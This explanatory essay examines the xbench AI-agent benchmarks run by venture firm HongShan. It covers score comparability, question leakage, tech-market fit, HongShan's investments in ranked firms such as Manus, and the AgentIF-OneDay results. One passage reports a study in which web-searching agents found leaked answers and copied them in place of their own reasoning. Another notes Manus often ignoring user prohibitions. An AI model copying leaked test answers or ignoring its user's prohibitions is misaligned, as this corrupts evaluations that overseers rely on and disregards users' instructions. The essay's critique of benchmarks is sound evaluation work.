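In its June 2025 report on the launch, MIT Technology Review quoted Zihan Zheng, a researcher who had worked on a rival coding benchmark. Zheng called xbench a promising start, but said it is very hard for benchmarks to include things so difficult to quantify. The gaps in the recruitment and marketing tests are evidence of this difficulty.

Model developers mostly use xbench's DeepSearch test. MiroMind's *xbench-DeepSearch* explains how to download the test and run it with MiroMind's agent software. In Wizwand's November 2025 results, MiroMind's 72-billion-parameter model ties with GPT-5 at 77.8, and Alibaba's Tongyi DeepResearch, a much smaller model, scores 75.

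Academics use it too. *TreeSeeker* (2026), a paper on how agents should back out of dead ends in a search, tests its method on DeepSearch, BrowseComp and BrowseComp-ZH. The researchers used a random sample of 100 questions from each of the last two because they couldn't afford to run them in full. DeepSearch has only 100 questions, which is probably one reason people use it.

xbench's newer tests have found users as well. The International Conference on Machine Learning lists *BabyVision* among its posters for 2026. Zheng, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *OneDayAgent*, tested their agent on AgentIF-OneDay and reported a record score of 0.821, against 0.799 for the best earlier system.

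In June 2026 they could no longer use the language model that had graded the earlier systems, so they switched to its successor, which scored the same work 3.12 percentage points lower. That difference is larger than their 2.2-point lead. Writing new questions can't solve this problem. The stricter judge worked against them, so the record looks safe, but a more lenient one could have produced a record without a better system. DeepSearch is less exposed to this because its judge only has to compare short answers.

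Scores that outsiders report for DeepSearch are often hard to compare. Tongyi DeepResearch scores 75 in Wizwand's table and 45 in the table in *TreeSeeker*. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 71 in November 2025 and 51 on the October questions, while Wizwand's *Search Agent Evaluation on XBench* lists it at 78 in May 2026 without naming the question set. Differences in the questions, the search tools or the number of steps allowed could each explain these gaps. An "xbench" score is hard to interpret unless the researcher says which questions the agent answered and what tools it had.

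### The old questions are still in use

In June 2026, eight months after its replacement came out, the May 2025 set still had more downloads. Researchers developing a new agent have good reason to prefer the older set, because they want to compare their agent with earlier ones and many of the published scores are on the old questions.

But the old set is becoming less useful for comparing the best systems. In Wizwand's November 2025 results, ten systems score between 67 and 77.8, and the margin of error on a score of 75 is about 8 points either way. Wizwand's *deep search* has a later best score of 82. The set isn't fully saturated, but the leading systems were already hard to tell apart a year ago, and developers have since released newer ones.

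The questions could also leak. Encryption keeps them out of search engines, but xbench publishes the decryption code on the same GitHub page, so a developer could still decrypt them and train on them. Encryption also no longer protects a question once someone posts it online in plain text.

*Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows that an agent that searches the web during a test can find the answers there. The study covered six medical benchmarks but not xbench. The agent found leaked answers to nearly a quarter of the questions in MedMCQA, a test from 2022, but to fewer than 1% in MedXpertQA, from 2025. When it found an answer, it usually dropped its own reasoning and copied the answer, and it was then right more than 95% of the time on most of the tests. The researchers estimate that leaks raised overall scores by up to 4%.

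The two tests probably differ because people have had longer to copy one test's questions to other websites, which is the best argument for HSG's original plan. Wang and colleagues recommend private or freshly generated questions for the same reason. If DeepSearch follows the same pattern, the May 2025 set will become less reliable each year, and publishing new questions won't help researchers who keep using the old ones. They could run both sets, using the new one as the main result and the old one for comparison with earlier papers. Each set has only 100 questions, so an extra run would cost between nothing and $200 at the prices in xbench's table.

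## Why would a venture firm run evaluations, and can its rankings be trusted?

According to MIT Technology Review's report on the launch, HongShan started xbench as an internal tool for deciding which models were worth investing in. When a founder claims that a new agent beats OpenAI's, the firm can test the claim by running both on the same private questions.

Besides finding rising stars, Chen and colleagues want to analyse the "competitive advantages and technological barriers" of teams in the same field, which an investor needs to know to judge whether a startup's lead will last. HSG also says it defines tasks from an industry's needs and looks for AI that can do them, even where no finished product exists. A valuable task on which every product scores badly is an opening for a new company. Above all, HSG wants to predict when a kind of product will become good and cheap enough to sell.

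HongShan probably benefits in other ways that it doesn't list. Its offer of private tests with feedback gives founders a reason to contact the firm before they need money, so it may see an unreleased agent before other investors do. A widely used benchmark also makes HongShan better known among engineers who may later start companies. There is no public evidence that HongShan has invested in a company because of a private test.

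Such a test is risky for a startup because it shows a potential investor, who may already back a competitor, exactly where the startup's product fails. HSG did not specify in its launch statement who inside the firm can see the results.

### When is an agent good enough to sell?

Developers can usually improve an agent's work by letting it reason for longer, run more searches or check its draft again, but this also costs more. HSG's idea of tech-market fit (TMF) starts from this trade-off, so Chen and colleagues want to plot products on a chart with cost on the horizontal axis and score on the vertical axis.

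On a chart of performance against cost, customers accept work in the upper left, where it is good and cheap, while technology can reach the lower right, where it is worse or more expensive. The cost of human labour partly determines what customers accept, since few will pay more for an agent than for a person who does equally good work. Technology-market fit (TMF) begins when the two regions meet, and until then nobody has a product to sell.

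In a hypothetical example, a recruiter who costs $60 an hour takes 40 minutes to write a candidate profile, so the profile costs $40. If an agent writes a draft for the recruiter to correct, the draft is worth $40 minus $1 for each minute of correction.

| Agent's effort | Score | Agent's cost | Correction time | Value of draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick | 50 | $0.50 | 40 minutes | $0 |
| Longer | 75 | $6 | 20 minutes | $20 |
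| Longest | 85 | $45 | 10 minutes | $30 |

Only the middle option has reached TMF, with a gain of $14 per profile. The quick draft is nearly free, but correcting it takes as long as starting from scratch. The longest effort produces the best draft but costs $15 more than it saves.

This depends heavily on the score being right. If the judge overrated the middle draft and it needs 36 minutes of correction, the draft is worth $4 and the agent loses money.

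A customer buys each profile at one level of quality, so the value an agent creates per task is the gap between worth and cost at that level. Chen and colleagues treat the area where the regions overlap as this value, which isn't quite right because the area includes gaps at levels the customer didn't buy.

HSG expects most professions to go through three stages. In the first, before TMF, agents are experimental tools with little effect on people's jobs. In the second, after TMF, agents take on repetitive work and people keep the difficult parts. Chen and colleagues suggest that companies may spend some of the savings on scarce senior experts. In the third, experts move from doing the work to setting standards and training specialised agents. HSG thinks better AI can bring a profession to the second stage, but that the third depends on people who know the profession well. It is inviting such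 people to build tests with it.

The 2025 paper didn't show that recruitment or marketing had reached TMF. The team recorded how long each task takes a person (44% of the marketing briefs take more than an hour) and planned to convert the times into money using experts' salaries. The published results include no salaries, agent costs or target scores, so they don't show whether o3's score of 78.5 in recruitment is high enough for a headhunter to pay for its work. The later DeepSearch-2510 ranking included prices, but not what the answers were worth to a customer.

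### HongShan's stakes in the companies it ranks

In its launch statement, HongShan calls itself "an independent third party" and promises objective, reproducible results. It doesn't compete with the developers it tests, but it isn't financially independent of them all, because it has invested in some. Manus is the best-documented case, and according to press reports HongShan has also backed MiniMax, Moonshot AI and StepFun. Manus, MiniMax and StepFun all appear in the DeepSearch-2510 ranking.

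HongShan was an early investor in Butterfly Effect, the startup behind Manus. Manus is an agent that browses the web and writes reports, among other tasks. Meta acquired the company on 29 December 2025, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026). The early investors reportedly left after the sale (China Money Network, *Tencent Enters Talks to Acquire Manus After Meta’s Deal Falls Through*, 2026).

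Beijing ordered Meta to undo the purchase in April 2026. By June, HongShan was taking part in a $2 billion buyback with the internet company Tencent and the venture firm ZhenFund, according to The Business Times' *Manus original investors plan to buy back AI firm from Meta* (2026). Manus is now independent again. In October it announced that it had raised more than $500 million, and AsiaOne's *Manus raises more than $639m after Meta exit* (2026) lists HSG among the existing investors that joined the round. (The $639 million in the headline is in Singapore dollars.)

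These dates matter because xbench ranked Manus first in its test of everyday tasks in January 2026. The team set up the agents in December, so HongShan probably still had a stake for much of the testing period. It may have had no stake when the paper came out, but it has one now. The published ranking came too late to raise the price Meta paid, though it could have helped Manus attract customers.

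Neither xbench paper discloses HongShan's holdings in its main text. The 2025 paper gives a HongShan email address in a footnote. *AgentIF-OneDay*, the January 2026 paper, gives only xbench's web and email addresses on its title page and doesn't mention HongShan in its main text, so a reader would have no reason to suspect that a venture firm was behind the ranking. It is also unclear whether HongShan has a stake in Genspark, which came second.

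HongShan has a strong reason to want accurate scores. If it invests in a startup because a faulty test made the agent look good, it loses its own money. But this incentive applies mainly to the scores it uses in-house. An investor can know exactly how good each product is and still be selective about which results to publish. A young company gets useful publicity from being included, even in fifth place.

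### Private tests and public scores

Letting developers choose whether to publish their private results is reasonable for startups with unfinished products, but it means the published scores will tend to be too high.

Suppose a developer tests five versions of an agent on 100 questions, and each version would get 50% right in the long run. The standard error of each score is 5 points, so if the results are independent, the best of the five will average about 56. If the developer announces only that score, the agent looks about six points better than it is, even if nobody cheated. The same thing happens if five companies with equally good agents each run the test once and only the highest scorer publishes.

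This problem doesn't arise when the xbench team picks public products and tests them itself, as it did in May 2025. But HSG doesn't publish the number of private tests, so when a developer announces a score from one, readers can't tell whether it was the only attempt.

### A test case: AgentIF-OneDay

AgentIF-OneDay is a useful check on the rankings because HongShan has backed two of the four products tested, Manus and MiniMax. The test has 104 tasks, about 60% of them from work and the rest from study and daily life. Some come with exact instructions, such as planning a trip to the AI conference NeurIPS, where the agent has to verify the venue and dates before it suggests a cheap route and a fast one from New York. In others, the rules are in an attached file. For example, the agent has to use a PDF of trade-in values and phone plans to find the cheapest way to buy a new iPhone. The remaining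 tasks involve changing existing work, such as rearranging a floor plan to fit a spreadsheet of constraints.

The rubrics have 767 scoring points in total, or about seven per task. A language model decides whether the agent's work meets each criterion, yes or no. The score for a task is

s = max(0, S⁺ − S⁻) / Sₘₐₓ

where S⁺ is the points earned, S⁻ is the points deducted for serious mistakes and Sₘₐₓ is the most an agent could earn. An agent that earns 6 out of 8 points and loses 2 for a mistake gets (6 − 2) / 8 = 0.5. An agent that earns 2 and loses 3 gets zero, and any further mistakes on that task cost it nothing. The final score is the average over all tasks.

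The team compared its judge, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, with people on 171 criteria from 28 tasks, and they agreed 80.1% of the time. GPT-5.1 agreed with people 63.8% of the time. This is an improvement on the professional tests, but a judge can often agree with people without judging well. If people mark 70% of the criteria as met, a judge that marks every one as met will agree with them 70% of the time. The 80.1% figure also doesn't show whether the judge's errors favoured a particular product, which matters more for a ranking than the number of errors.

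These are the results, with the paper's scores converted to a scale of 100. The domain averages are calculated from the paper's separate scores for work, life and study, weighted by each domain's share of the tasks.

| Product | Overall score | Domain average | Obeying prohibitions | Minutes per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manus | 64.5 | 69.5 | 52.9 | 8 |
| Genspark | 63.5 | 71.0 | 82.4 | 8 |
| ChatGPT-Agent | 62.6 | 68.8 | 82.4 | 11 |
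| MiniMax Agent | 56.2 | not published | 58.8 | 24 |

The results are decent evidence against crude favouritism. MiniMax came last by more than six points, and OpenAI, a US company, led xbench's 2025 rankings. The team also used ChatGPT to find attachments for some tasks, so if the test's construction favoured any product, it was probably OpenAI's.

Manus's first place means very little, though, because Manus, Genspark and ChatGPT-Agent are effectively tied. One point on a test of 104 tasks equals about one task. Assuming the same 30-point spread as earlier for recruitment, the margin of error on the difference between two products is about 6 points either way. OneDayAgent's change of judge also moved scores by more than the gap between first place and third.

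The domain averages put Genspark first and Manus second. The published order may still be right, because the team seems to have calculated the domain scores differently. The paper also breaks the results down by type of task and by whether a task has attachments, and both breakdowns reproduce the overall scores to within about 0.1 points. The domain averages are 5 to 7.5 points higher than the overall scores, and the paper doesn't explain why. So a different scoring rule, or perhaps an error, is enough to change which product ranks first. An evaluator that has invested in one of the products should choose its scoring rule before it sees any results.

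Manus also did worst at avoiding things the user had told the agent not to do. The sample is small. The scores are consistent with 9 out of 17 for Manus and 14 out of 17 for Genspark and ChatGPT-Agent. In their discussion, the researchers mention the tie at the top but not who came last, and they call Manus "the ultimate life assistant". They use similar slogans for ChatGPT and Genspark, so this looks more like enthusiasm for agents in general than favouritism towards Manus.

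I would be more worried about the paper's main conclusion.

The team argues that agents built on other companies' models now match those from the model developers, and that competition will shift to product design and user data. That conclusion favors an investor in startups like Manus. The evidence is that three products scored nearly the same on one test. The paper reports how long the agents took but not what they cost, which matters because a startup that builds on someone else's model has to pay for every use.

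### Other evaluators with something to sell

Like HongShan, some other benchmark makers have a stake in the results. OpenAI built GDPval, which tests AI on work from 44 occupations and ranks OpenAI's own models against competitors' models. Mercor, which supplies AI companies with training data written by experts, publishes APEX, a test of professional work in fields such as law and investment banking. A test that exposes a model's weaknesses can help Mercor sell the data to fix them.

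OpenAI's conflict of interest is at least obvious, because its name is on both GDPval and some of the models it tests. In the first GDPval results, published in 2025, professionals compared pieces of work without knowing who or what had produced them, and a model from OpenAI's rival Anthropic did better than the other models. Blind grading by recruiters and marketers would make xbench's professional tests much easier to trust.

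HongShan's easiest safeguard would be a dated note beside each product saying whether the firm has a stake in it. The note would warn readers of a possible bias, but it wouldn't help them check the scores. xbench could let others regrade the same work by publishing the agents' answers and the judge's decision on every criterion. It could also release the full test, since its public AgentIF-OneDay dataset had 58 entries in June 2026, compared with 104 tasks in the paper.

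Private tests need a different rule. Developers could agree to publication before they see their scores, or HSG could publish how many attempts each developer made. Separating the people who run the tests from those who choose the investments would also help, since Yuan Gong appears to do both.

An outside group could also run the tests. At the speeds reported in the paper, the four agents would need about 89 hours in total to complete all 104 tasks, or a little over 40 hours if run side by side.
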